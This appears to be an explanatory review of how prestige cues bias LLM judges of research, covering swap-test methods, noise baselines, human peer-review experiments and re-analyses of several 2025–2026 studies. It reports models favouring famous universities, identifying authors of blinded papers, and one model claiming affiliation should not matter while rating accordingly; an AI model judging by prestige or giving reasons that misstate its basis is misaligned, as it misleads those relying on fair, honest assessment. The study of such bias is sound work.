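# Institutional and Brand Prestige in LLM Judgments of Research Quality

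## How prestige can distort a judgment of research, and how this is tested

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that scores, compares, ranks or selects pieces of work. Given a scientific manuscript, it does part of a peer reviewer's job by returning a rating, or a verdict with reasons. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) lists several places where this already happens. AAAI-26, a large artificial-intelligence conference, gave every main-track submission an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who worked under a no-LLM policy reported using an LLM anyway.

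Manuscripts usually carry prestige cues, which are any information that signals standing rather than content, such as a university, a famous author, a venue, a citation count, or a company or product name. Human readers respond to these cues. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, in which eminent scientists get a disproportionate share of the credit and unknown ones get too little. Language models may pick up the same habit from text that people wrote. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of this text carries author names and affiliations, so a model may reproduce its writers' preferences or even enlarge them. It is hard to test whether a given model does so, because research quality and institutional prestige tend to be correlated.

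### How prestige reaches a verdict

The simplest way prestige can distort a judgment is through a visible label, as when a paper scores higher because its title page names MIT. Blinding prevents this by removing names, affiliations and other identity information before judging.

Even when a paper is blinded, prestige can still affect a model's judgment if the model recognizes who wrote the paper or which system it describes. Guo tested for this recognition by giving models only titles, some of them from papers that ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, had already accepted or rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 of the decided papers, all correctly. An older version, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted all 11 decided papers that it marked as familiar, where Guo expected it to accept 5. Memory of the decisions could explain that result as easily as memory of the authors. The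 model's reports of familiarity are also unreliable, since Opus 4.6 marked as familiar some papers that first appeared months after its release.

A model can recognise a paper's author even if the paper was not in its training data. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B, on papers published after the models' training. They supplied only the title, the abstract and five candidate authors, four of them researchers on similar topics. Qwen ranked the true author first in 42% of cases, against 20% for random guessing. Llama did so in 37% of cases when the four wrong candidates came from a source that matched topics more closely. Gloire and Mitra report a nearly fourfold improvement over twenty graduate researchers, who scored 11%. But the researchers did worse than chance, so Qwen's improvement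 over random guessing is more informative. When the models had to name authors without a shortlist, their answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Both models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

Some audits choose papers whose review decisions the models are unlikely to remember. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used ICLR 2026 submissions because the September 2025 deadline fell after the training cut-off of both models it tested. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), which used finance and accounting papers, instead checked the model's memory by asking for each finance paper's publication status in a fresh session. The model answered that it did not know for 96% of the papers when given only the title, and for 90% when given the authors as well. Such checks make it unlikely that a model is remembering a decision, but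 they don't rule out the kind of inference that Gloire and Mitra measured.

Prestige can also affect judgments through features of the text that well-resourced groups produce more often, such as fluent English, large experiments and careful figures. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a warning from earlier work on economics journals that affiliation is hard to separate from quality, because researchers at rich institutions have more capacity to produce polished and innovative papers. LLM judges do respond to presentation. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a single automated rewrite of ICLR 2026 papers raised the scores from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often than it lowered them. If the rewrite makes a paper clearer, some of the increase is deserved. But a group that can pay for editing benefits whether or not the increase is deserved, and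 blinding does not remove that advantage.

### Separating prestige from quality

A simple model shows what the experiments have to pull apart:

score = quality + b × prestige + noise

Let prestige equal 1 for a paper from a high-standing university and 0 for any other paper. Then b is the number of points that prestige adds to the score of a paper of given quality, and noise is chance variation that averages out to zero. Now compare the average scores of the two groups:

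raw gap = (difference in average quality) + b

The raw gap confounds prestige bias with real differences in paper quality, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. If papers from high-standing universities are better, a judge with no prestige bias will still show a raw gap.

A swap test avoids the problem by changing only the prestige cue attached to a text and measuring how the verdict changes. The paper's quality is the same under both labels, so it cancels when one verdict is subtracted from the other, and the average difference is b, the effect of the label.

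Suppose an LLM judge gives papers from famous universities an average of 6.4 on a ten-point scale and all other papers 5.6, a gap of 0.8. An experimenter then has the judge score every paper twice, once with a famous university on the title page and once with an obscure one, and finds that the famous name raises the score by an average of 0.1. The label accounts for 0.1 points of the gap, and the remaining 0.7 needs another explanation.

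Suppose a judge scores papers from famous universities 0.8 points higher than other papers, but swapping the university labels on the same papers changes the scores by only 0.1 points. The printed labels cannot explain the remaining 0.7 points, at least for these labels and papers. That remainder may reflect quality, but it may also reflect polish or the judge's preference for topics that only large laboratories can afford to study. It may also include recognition of the real authors. If the judge identifies them despite a false label, their standing affects both versions equally and cancels out of the comparison, as quality does. The 0.7 points therefore don't measure how much better the famous universities' papers are. Those papers could be 0.7 points better, or they could be 0.2 points better while the judge adds 0.5 for fluent prose and expensive experiments. Both cases would produce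 a raw gap of 0.8 and a swap gap of 0.1. Distinguishing them would require editing the prose while holding the science fixed, or finding a measure of quality that doesn't depend on polish.

The swap gap compares only two labels, so it cannot distinguish a bonus for the famous university from a penalty for the obscure one unless the experimenter adds a version with no name. It is also an average, so it can be small even when the label changes many decisions, if the judge relies on the label only for borderline papers. Whether the gap should be zero is disputed, since prestige may be useful evidence about a paper that is hard to check.

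### Why agreement with citations does not clear a judge

A judge's scores can also be checked against a quality proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for research quality such as citations, acceptance or journal rank. This is easier than running a swap test, but prestige raises the proxy too. Prestige is then a confounder, a factor that affects both the judge's score and the proxy, so the two can agree because both reflect prestige rather than quality.

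The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking of judges. Suppose quality and prestige are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Citations equal quality plus prestige plus noise, Judge A's scores equal quality plus noise, and Judge B's scores equal quality plus prestige plus noise, where each noise term also has a variance of 1. Judge A's scores correlate with citations at 0.41 and Judge B's at 0.67, so anyone choosing between them on citations would pick B, whose scores are biased by prestige. But A's scores correlate more strongly with quality itself, at 0.71 compared with 0.58 for B.

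Pataranutaporn and colleagues had four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku) score anonymized economics papers, then compared the scores with the rank of the journals that had published them. They call journal rank an "objective benchmark", but they also report that most economics journals let referees see authors' names, so the benchmark already includes any weight the referees gave to those names. Removing the names kept them from affecting the models' scores, but the models and the journals could still have rewarded the same polish.

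Citations are no safer as a check, although some systems use them as the target for ranking papers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an older study by Laband and Piette, who found that economics journals more readily accepted papers by authors with ties to the editor, and that these papers later received more citations. Editors may have used their connections to find good work, or well-connected authors may attract citations for the same reasons they attract acceptances, and it is impossible to tell from the citations which explanation is right.

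### The repeat-run baseline

A language model normally draws each word at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. If the verdict changes when an experimenter changes the university, the cause may be chance. A swap test therefore needs a repeat-run baseline, which is how often the judge changes its verdict when the same prompt is run again. Experimenters can then compare this baseline with the flip rate, the share of decisions that change when only the prestige cue changes.

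An LLM judge's verdict can vary between runs even when no prestige cue changes. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini choose the better of two answers to 29 general questions on writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, fifty times for each question. On average, 13.6% of runs departed from the majority verdict, but the rate was only 4% to 6% for the median question and 56% for the worst. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of nearly equal quality. The order of the answers was also shuffled, so some of the variation may come from the order rather than chance. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

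These numbers understate the problem for a simple swap test. If a judge gives its minority verdict in 14% of runs, two runs disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). An experimenter who ran each version of a paper once could therefore see about a quarter of the verdicts change even if prestige had no effect. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of LLM judges for software, includes repeat tests because a reported difference may otherwise be sampling noise.

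More recent models can be steadier, but they vary. When Guo re-ran four of them on 22 to 24 papers each, the verdict switched between acceptance and rejection for one paper with Claude Opus 4.6, one with Claude Opus 5.5, three with Gemini 4 Hydrogen and five with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A baseline measured on one model therefore can't be used for another.

The direction of the changes helps distinguish a prestige effect from chance. A prestige effect pushes papers one way, while chance moves them both ways, as it did with Gemini 3.8 Flash, where two of the five went up and three went down. If 15 of 100 verdicts change, an eight-to-seven split in favour of the famous university is little evidence of a prestige effect, but a fourteen-to-one split is much stronger evidence.

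We can use the same reasoning to work out how many papers a test of numerical scores needs. If a single score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and its average over 100 papers has a standard error of 0.07. The swap gap of 0.1 from the earlier example is then less than one and a half standard errors from zero, too small to report as a finding. With 400 papers, the standard error falls to 0.035, and the same gap becomes hard to attribute to chance.

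### Experiments on human reviewers

Human reviewers gave weight to names before LLM judges existed, and studies of them ran into all of these problems earlier. In a test published in 1982, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Nine reached full review undetected, and the journals rejected eight of them. The test had no repeat-run baseline, so nobody knows how many of the nine would have been rejected a second time under their real authors' names. A later experiment at the NIPS machine-learning conference suggested that a committee choosing again would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers it accepted the first time.

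Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin ran a larger and better controlled study at a conference on web search and data mining, reported in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017). They randomly assigned half the programme committee to single-blind review, where reviewers could see the authors' names and affiliations, and half to double-blind review, where they could not. Two reviewers from each half assessed each of the 500 papers. Tomkins and colleagues then tested whether the authors' standing predicted a positive score from a single-blind reviewer after controlling for the paper's quality, which they estimated from the two double-blind reviews.

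When reviewers could see authors' names, an author from one of the top fifty computer-science universities multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.58, a famous author by 1.63, and an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook by 2.10. The last of these effects would raise a 25% chance of a positive score to about 41%. Each of the three effects was equivalent to an increase of between 0.57 and 0.92 standard deviations in the quality measure. Average scores in the two halves of the committee did not differ significantly, so visible names seem to have changed which papers reviewers favoured without making reviewers more generous overall.

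This was not a swap test, because every paper kept its true authors. Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who could see names bid for fewer papers and favoured top universities and companies, so the two groups of reviewers were not comparable for each paper. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) raised a subtler objection. Two double-blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38), so their average is a noisy measure of quality. If papers from top universities are better, adjusting for a noisy measure removes only part of that difference, and the rest appears as bias in the statistical model. In the earlier example, with a true quality difference of 0.7 and a true b of 0.1, if half of the quality measure's variation within each group is noise, a linear version of the analysis estimates b as 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 =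 0.45. In simulations with no bias, Stelmakh and colleagues found conditions in which the WSDM test, designed to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, raised one at least half the time. Their aim was not to show that the WSDM bias was absent. The conference moved to double-blind review from 2018.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) varied which of a manuscript's two real authors was named to reviewers, which was possible because both were on the research team. Vernon Smith won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations; Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the affiliation stayed constant. A finance journal sent the manuscript out with Smith named as corresponding author, with Inoua named, or with no name. The cleanest comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations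 named no author, since a name in the invitation also affects who agrees to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Advised rejection | Advised acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Little-known author | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Including a version with no name separates the bonus for a famous name from the penalty for an unknown one, which swapping two labels cannot do. Compared with that version, the laureate's name lowered the share of reviewers who recommended rejection by about 26 percentage points, and the unknown name raised it by 17. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a favourable first impression spreads to qualities that the rater has not examined.

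A 43-point difference between two names on the same text is a very large effect, and no difference in quality can explain it. But it comes from one manuscript and about as extreme a contrast in fame as economics offers. Milder contrasts produce smaller effects. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, an experiment in which scientists rated abstracts, found only weak evidence of bias by country or institution. A field experiment on 530 conference submissions, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, found that single-blind reviews favoured senior coauthors. The single-blind and double-blind lists of top-rated submissions overlapped by only 40%, partly because the reviews were noisy.

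Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) conclude in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* that "the problem is noise, not bias". They analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts had given to 193,128 biomedical papers on H1 Connect, a platform where specialists recommend published work as good, very good or exceptional. Differences in how severe the experts were accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between the papers for 18%. In a fuller model that also allowed for experts weighing a paper's attributes differently, the experts accounted for 61% and the papers together with their journals for 7%. Gender and affiliation explained less than 1%.

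The data do not fully support that conclusion for prestige. The analysis defines affiliation as the country or region of the papers' authors and the expert, so it does not compare famous universities with obscure ones. One model did include journal prestige. Papers in more prestigious journals received slightly higher ratings, and experts disagreed little about how much the journal should count. But the experts had chosen which published papers to recommend, and prestige may already have influenced that choice. Reporting an effect as a share of variance can also make a real effect look trivial. If half the papers have a prestigious label and the label adds a fifth of a standard deviation to the score, it explains only 1% of the variance but still changes the outcome for some papers near a cut-off.

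The finding about judges applies more directly to machines. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 placed 82% of a set of ICLR 2027 submissions on the accept side, while Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, placed 12% of the same submissions there. The two versions differed in severity as much as two very different referees might, so a value of b measured on one is weak evidence about the other.

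## Machine-learning papers with the university changed

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) ran a swap test on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, six accepted and six rejected from each of 21 sub-fields. The LLM judge received each paper's title, abstract and full text, with the name of one author and one institution. The prompt asked for a short, "extremely selective and critical" review and an overall rating from 1 to 10. It gave no instruction to use or ignore the author's identity.

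Eight of the institutions are near the top of common university rankings: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Cambridge, ETH Zurich, TU Munich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Peking and Tsinghua. The other eight rank much lower: Savannah State and Texas A&M–Kingsville in the United States, Rostock in Germany, Henan in China, Dong A in Vietnam, Gondar in Ethiopia, Lagos in Nigeria and Midlands State in Zimbabwe. Each institution appeared once with a common male name from its country and once with a female one, so a judge reviewed each paper 16 times under higher-ranked institutions and 16 times under lower-ranked ones. Pairing every review in one group with every review in the other gives 256 comparisons per paper.

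The nine judges were small or inexpensive models from 2024 and early 2025, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Seven have downloadable weights: Ministral 8B (eight billion parameters, a rough measure of size), Llama 3.1 in 8B and 70B versions, Mistral Small, QwQ 32B, and two models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, one built on Llama 8B and one on Qwen 32B. The other two were Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini. Macharla Vasu and colleagues state that all nine came out before the ICLR 2025 submission deadline, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, more than three months after the deadline. Some judges may therefore have been trained on some of these papers, which could weaken the effect of a false label.

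### Hard and soft ratings

The study records two kinds of rating. The hard rating is the integer that the model outputs when it always picks the most probable next word. For the soft rating, the experimenters keep the comments the model has just written, read off the probability it gives to each possible rating, and take the average:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r | paper, label, comments), summed over r = 1 to 10

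Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.70 to a rating of 6 and 0.30 to a rating of 7 when a paper lists MIT, and 0.80 and 0.20 when it lists Gondar. The hard rating is 6 in both cases, so the two tie. The soft rating is 6.30 for MIT and 6.20 for Gondar, so MIT wins.

The two measures can differ widely, as they did for Ministral 8B. On accepted papers, 94.2% of its hard comparisons were ties, while the higher-ranked institution won 4.3% and the lower-ranked one 1.5%. In soft ratings, the higher-ranked institution won 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one 26.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias and suggest that post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, may mask the preference without removing it.

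Rounding is a simpler explanation than masking. An integer rating hides any difference too small to change the most probable number, however the model was trained, and the example above can be explained without masking. Testing for masking would require the same models before post-training, which the study did not include. Soft wins also don't measure the size of a difference, because a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of a whole point.

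Leaving out ties makes the hard and soft ratings comparable. With ties excluded, Ministral's ratings of accepted papers favoured the higher-ranked institution in 74% of hard comparisons and 72% of soft ones. The soft ratings show the same lean in many more comparisons. The table gives the same calculation for every model, with accepted and rejected papers combined, though the study has no soft ratings for the last two models.

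| Model | Hard: higher-ranked wins | Hard: lower-ranked wins | Hard: tied | Higher-ranked share of untied, hard | Higher-ranked share of untied, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 5% | 2% | 93% | 75% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 2% | 94% | 61% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 1% | 96% | 74% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14% | 10% | 76% | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 14% | 10% | 76% | 59% | 55% |
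| Mistral Small | 14% | 5% | 81% | 74% | 70% |
| QwQ 32B | 22% | 10% | 68% | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26% | 8% | 66% | 78% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 15% | 7% | 78% | 70% | – |

All nine models favour the higher-ranked institutions, but by very different amounts. The lead (wins minus losses) ranges from about 1 percentage point for Llama 3.1 8B to 19 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and averages 7. If untied ratings usually differ by one point, the higher-ranked label adds an average of about 0.01 points on the ten-point scale for the Llama model and 0.19 for Gemini. These are rough estimates of b, the prestige effect in the previous section's simple model.

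Averaged over the models, the lead is positive in all 21 sub-fields, from 1.4 percentage points in neuroscience and cognitive science to 9.6 in neurosymbolic AI. Each sub-field has twelve papers, so the differences between them may be noise. The overall direction depends less on sample size. The 2025 version of *Justice in Judgment* used 126 papers and found the same lean in all nine models. On accepted papers, doubling the sample lowered Ministral's soft win rate from 71.5% to 68.6% and widened Gemini's hard lead from 12 points to 18.

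### Mostly tied ratings and win rates near 90%

Elsewhere in the study, a table of significance tests gives much larger numbers, with the higher-ranked group's win rate at 94.2% for GPT-4o mini, 90.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 87.9% for Ministral 8B. The caption describes these as percentages of papers, but they exclude every paper without a winner. The published confidence intervals fit 81 wins in 86 papers for GPT-4o mini, 19 in 21 for Llama and 51 in 58 for Ministral. Those wins are 32%, 8% and 20% of all 252 papers.

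Counting by paper also pushes the win rate up. Suppose a judge gives a paper a 7 under six of the 16 higher-ranked profiles and two of the 16 lower-ranked ones, and a 6 under all the others. The higher-ranked group then wins 84 of the 256 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 152. It wins 81% of the untied comparisons, but counting by paper records a single win for the group. A judge with many such papers could have a win rate close to 100% even though most of its comparisons are ties.

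The direction of the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the labels made no difference, a split as uneven as 19 to 2 would occur about twice in ten thousand tries. But a small effect can produce the same p-value as a large one if it nearly always goes in the same direction.

Swapping one famous institution for another is a more useful baseline here than repeating the same prompt. The hard ratings involve no random choice of words, so a repeat run should give nearly the same answer. Changing a word in the prompt, however, can change the written comments and alter the rating, even if the word carries no prestige. GPT-4o mini rated 30 papers higher under MIT than under TU Munich, and 29 lower. Between MIT and Savannah State, it rated 51 papers higher under MIT and 13 lower. The difference in prestige barely increased the number of changed ratings, from 59 to 64, but it shifted them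 from an almost even split to about four to one in favor of MIT.

### Seniority and publication record

Two further tests kept the institution and the author's name fixed. One presented the author as either a senior principal investigator (the head of a research group) or an undergraduate. The other listed either 100 publications at top venues or none. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/63, which suggests that these tests used 63 accepted and 63 rejected papers, half the full sample.

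The next table shows by how many percentage points the more prestigious version led in hard ratings. For seniority and publications, each figure averages the results for accepted and rejected papers under a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked affiliation.

| Model | University | Seniority | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 19 | 40 | 22 |
| QwQ 32B | 13 | 22 | 42 |
| Mistral Small | 9 | 31 | 35 |
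| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 18 | 41 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Ministral 8B | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 8 | 11 |

In every model, both of these cues had a larger effect than the university. For accepted papers under a lower-ranked affiliation, GPT-4o mini preferred the author with 100 publications in 52.4% of cases and never preferred the author with none. According to the study's text, the longer record won in 20% to 50% or more of cases in every model, but the detailed results give 6% to 11% for Ministral. The two DeepSeek models also have identical results for accepted papers to one decimal place, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

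The comparison between cues is not entirely fair. A title page normally names the author's university but not the number of top publications they have, and a judge may take such an unusual detail as a hint that it should matter. The contrasts are also extreme, and neither test reports a version without the cue.

### Changes in acceptance decisions

A change in rating matters most when it moves a paper across the line between acceptance and rejection. Macharla Vasu and colleagues simulated these decisions for four models. They had each model rate the papers without author information, set a threshold from those ratings, and counted how many decisions changed when they added a name and institution.

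The acceptance threshold in the final ACL version of the study is a problem. ICLR 2025 accepted 31.7% of its submissions, and the study sets the threshold at the 31.7th percentile of each model's ratings. Percentiles count from the bottom, so on a literal reading about 68% of papers would pass. Accepting the top 31.7% would need the 68.3rd percentile. Either the description is wrong or the simulated conference was far more lenient than ICLR. The answer determines which papers are close enough to the threshold for their decisions to flip. Whole-number ratings add to the problem because many papers share the same score.

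For QwQ 32B, a higher-ranked label turned 21.4% of rejected papers into acceptances, but a lower-ranked label did the same for 17.5%, so this is weaker evidence of prestige bias than the first figure alone suggests. The next table converts the reported percentages into numbers of papers. The percentages are all multiples of 1/126, which fits either the 126 accepted and 126 rejected ICLR papers or the smaller sample of 126 papers in total.

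| Model | Higher-ranked label: gained / lost | Net | Lower-ranked label: gained / lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9 / 24 | −15 | 6 / 29 | −23 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 8 / 22 | −14 | 4 / 30 | −26 |
| QwQ 32B | 27 / 4 | +23 | 22 / 10 | +12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 21 / 13 | +8 | 13 / 22 | −9 |

Adding any author made QwQ's judgments more favourable and those of both DeepSeek models less favourable. Only Gemini's judgments rose under the higher-ranked labels and fell under the lower-ranked ones, the pattern that Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe as general. The effect of rank is the difference between the two net figures, which is 8, 12, 11 and 17 papers in the four models, always in favour of the higher-ranked institutions. For QwQ, this is less than half of the 27 papers that the headline figure of 21.4% represents.

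Human decisions at the same conference offer a rough comparison. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studied ICLR submissions with scores near the cut-off, where the decision falls to an area chair, the senior reviewer in charge of a paper. Among papers with equal reviewer scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 computer-science institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than those with one. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint had revealed the authors before the decision and 0.2 points when none had. For QwQ, the two groups of labels differ by 4 points in rejected papers gained and 5 points in accepted papers lost.

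Those figures are close to the human gap for identifiable authors, but they measure different things. The human papers kept their real authors, so area chairs may have seen merits that the scores missed. Ibrahim and colleagues checked later citations and other outcomes, and found no evidence that the chairs held papers from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard. The chairs may have used the authors' standing as a reasonably accurate guess at quality, which double-blind review exists to prevent. In a swap test, the label is false and unrelated to the paper's quality, so it can't help the judge assess that paper. But the judge doesn't know the label is false, and trusting famous institutions might still make its judgments more accurate on papers with true labels.

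### What the judges wrote about affiliation

Some reviews mention the institution. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", and rated the paper 6. It rated the same paper 8 when the affiliation was Peking University. Its reviews included similar comments about Midlands State and Savannah State, but never mentioned a higher-ranked institution. QwQ 32B's reviews did, and favorably. One said, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Others cited an MIT affiliation as a reason for high confidence in the model's own assessment.

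QwQ also wrote disclaimers that its ratings did not match. In one review it wrote that Savannah State might not be a top institution, "but that shouldn't affect the review", and gave the paper a 7, while the Tsinghua version received an 8. Sometimes it favored the less prestigious university. QwQ wrote that another Savannah State paper might be its authors' first submission to a top venue and gave it an 8, one point more than the MIT version received.

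The published excerpts are illustrations, and the study doesn't count how often such remarks occur or accompany a lower rating. A model's stated reason may also differ from the cause of its rating. Still, the remarks about resources point to a weakness of false labels. One of the papers was ZAPBench, a benchmark for predicting activity across the whole brain of a zebrafish, and QwQ wrote that it might not expect such a dataset from Savannah State. A lone author at a small teaching-focused university is unlikely to produce a project of that scale, so some of the penalty may reflect a mismatch between label and content. That mismatch would not arise for papers that researchers at Savannah State actually write.

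### University rank and country

Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe their method as changing one attribute at a time. In the university test, however, the country and the author's name change too. A paper by Liam Smith of MIT becomes a paper by Tatenda Moyo of Midlands State. Four of the lower-ranked institutions are in Vietnam, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, and none of the higher-ranked ones are. The average gap therefore combines three effects:

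measured gap = effect of rank + effect of country + effect of name

A person's country can sway a model even when no university is named. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, identical except for their countries. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n E2B, favoured people from the Global North. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, mostly when the person came from a poor country. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved everybody, so the preferences appeared only when the models had to choose between two people.

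Sharing a dataset is a different task from reviewing, and the task can change the result: affiliation has almost no weight when models choose which paper to recommend. But the split suggests that the mixed design could mislead when applied to stronger models. A preference for rich countries could inflate the apparent effect of rank in a small model. In a larger model, a tendency to favor an author in Ethiopia could cancel a real preference for MIT, and the test would show little or no gap.

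Pairs of institutions in the same country avoid most of this, and the study's results include a few. MIT and Savannah State are both American and appeared with the same two names. QwQ rated 72 papers higher under MIT and 22 higher under Savannah State. The split was 51 to 13 for GPT-4o mini, 52 to 22 for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B and 12 to 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Replacing Savannah State with Midlands State, which is in Zimbabwe, changed these results little. GPT-4o mini's split became 56 to 10, QwQ's 66 to 27 and Llama's 13 to 3. Most of the gap for these models therefore does not seem to depend on the country. The gap between MIT and Savannah State may reflect racial associations as well as rank, because Savannah State is a historically Black university.

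Other results suggest that country has some influence. Peking or Tsinghua came last among the eight higher-ranked institutions in seven of the nine models. Rostock, in Germany, did best of the lower-ranked group with four models, and with Gemini it won 11.5% of its comparisons, while Midlands State won 5.7%. Yet Savannah State finished last of all sixteen institutions with five models, below every African university tested, so a simple preference for rich countries can't explain the order. A cleaner design would hold location fixed, for example by pairing a famous university with an obscure one in the same state.

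## One manuscript under four universities

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired two famous universities, Harvard and Stanford, each with a little-known public university in the same state. Harvard's match was Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford's was California State University, Stanislaus, about 90 miles away. The paired universities therefore don't differ in country and differ little in region.

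The texts were ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading multidisciplinary journal. Four came from the physical and mathematical sciences, three from biology and medicine, and three from the social sciences. Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names and made each article look like a working paper. They also altered the titles and abstracts, because GPT-4o mini had correctly identified who wrote six of the ten.

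They then invented 40 authors, 20 women and 20 men, with names that suggest different racial and ethnic backgrounds. They paired every author with every university and every paper, and the model assessed each combination 50 times, which makes 80,000 named trials (40 × 4 × 10 × 50). Another 500 trials, 50 per paper, had no author. Each trial consisted of five separate prompts, so the experiment produced 402,500 responses, all from the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini.

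Two of the prompts cast the model as a journal editor, who scored the manuscript from 1 to 100 and decided whether to desk-reject it (turn it down without sending it to reviewers). The other three cast it as a specialist reviewer, who gave a score, wrote comments and recommended for or against rejection. Reviewer prompts also included recent PNAS abstracts from the same field as a guide to current standards. The published version of the last prompt specifies an answer of 1 or 0, but Howell and colleagues describe some of the answers as phrases such as "Accept/Minor Revision", so they may have used different wording.

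Because every paper appears under every label, the design avoids some weaknesses of Peters and Ceci's resubmission study. Garfield (1993), in *Refereeing and Peer Review*, collected the objections to that study. One critic pointed out that it had no control group, and two others wanted articles from high-status authors resubmitted under equally high-status names. Two more complained that the invented institutions sounded too remote from mainstream psychology. Bridgewater and Stanislaus are real universities that teach all the fields in the experiment.

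### The size of the university effect

The table gives the average results for manuscripts with no author, with an author at one of the two little-known universities, and with an author at Harvard or Stanford.

| Measure | No author | Bridgewater or Stanislaus | Harvard or Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's score | 81.4 | 81.7 | 82.5 |
| Editor's desk rejections | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Reviewer's score | 71.8 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
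| Reviewer's rejections | 8.2% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| Problems raised per review | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

A little-known university lowered the editor's score by 0.8 points (about 1.0%, or 0.08 standard deviations) and the reviewer's score by 0.4 points (about 0.6% in the main regression, or 0.05 standard deviations). The reviewer's rejection rate rose by half a percentage point, or one extra rejection in 200 reviews. The overall rejection rate was 6.7%.

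The editor's gap of 0.8 points on a hundred-point scale is about the same size as the gap in the earlier swap test on ICLR papers. In that test, GPT-4o mini's lead of 9 percentage points for higher-ranked universities corresponded to roughly 0.09 points on a ten-point scale.

The rejection results depend on very few papers. The editor never desk-rejected any of the seven physical and social science papers, so the overall rate of 10% means it rejected a third of the biology manuscripts. This would happen if it always rejected one of the three biology papers and never rejected the other two. The university's effect on the reviewer's rejections also came from biology, where it was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.0 in the other two fields.

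If one biology paper attracted nearly all of the reviewer's rejections, its rejection rate would have been about 64% under Harvard or Stanford and 69% under the other two universities, and the label would have made no difference to the other nine papers. The half-point average difference would then understate the effect the label can have on a borderline paper and overstate its effect on a strong one. Results for individual papers would show whether this happened. All ten papers had already passed review at PNAS, so probably few were borderline.

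Having GPT-4o mini review one paper thousands of times gives a precise estimate of how it treats that paper, but little evidence of how it would treat an eleventh paper or a fifth university.

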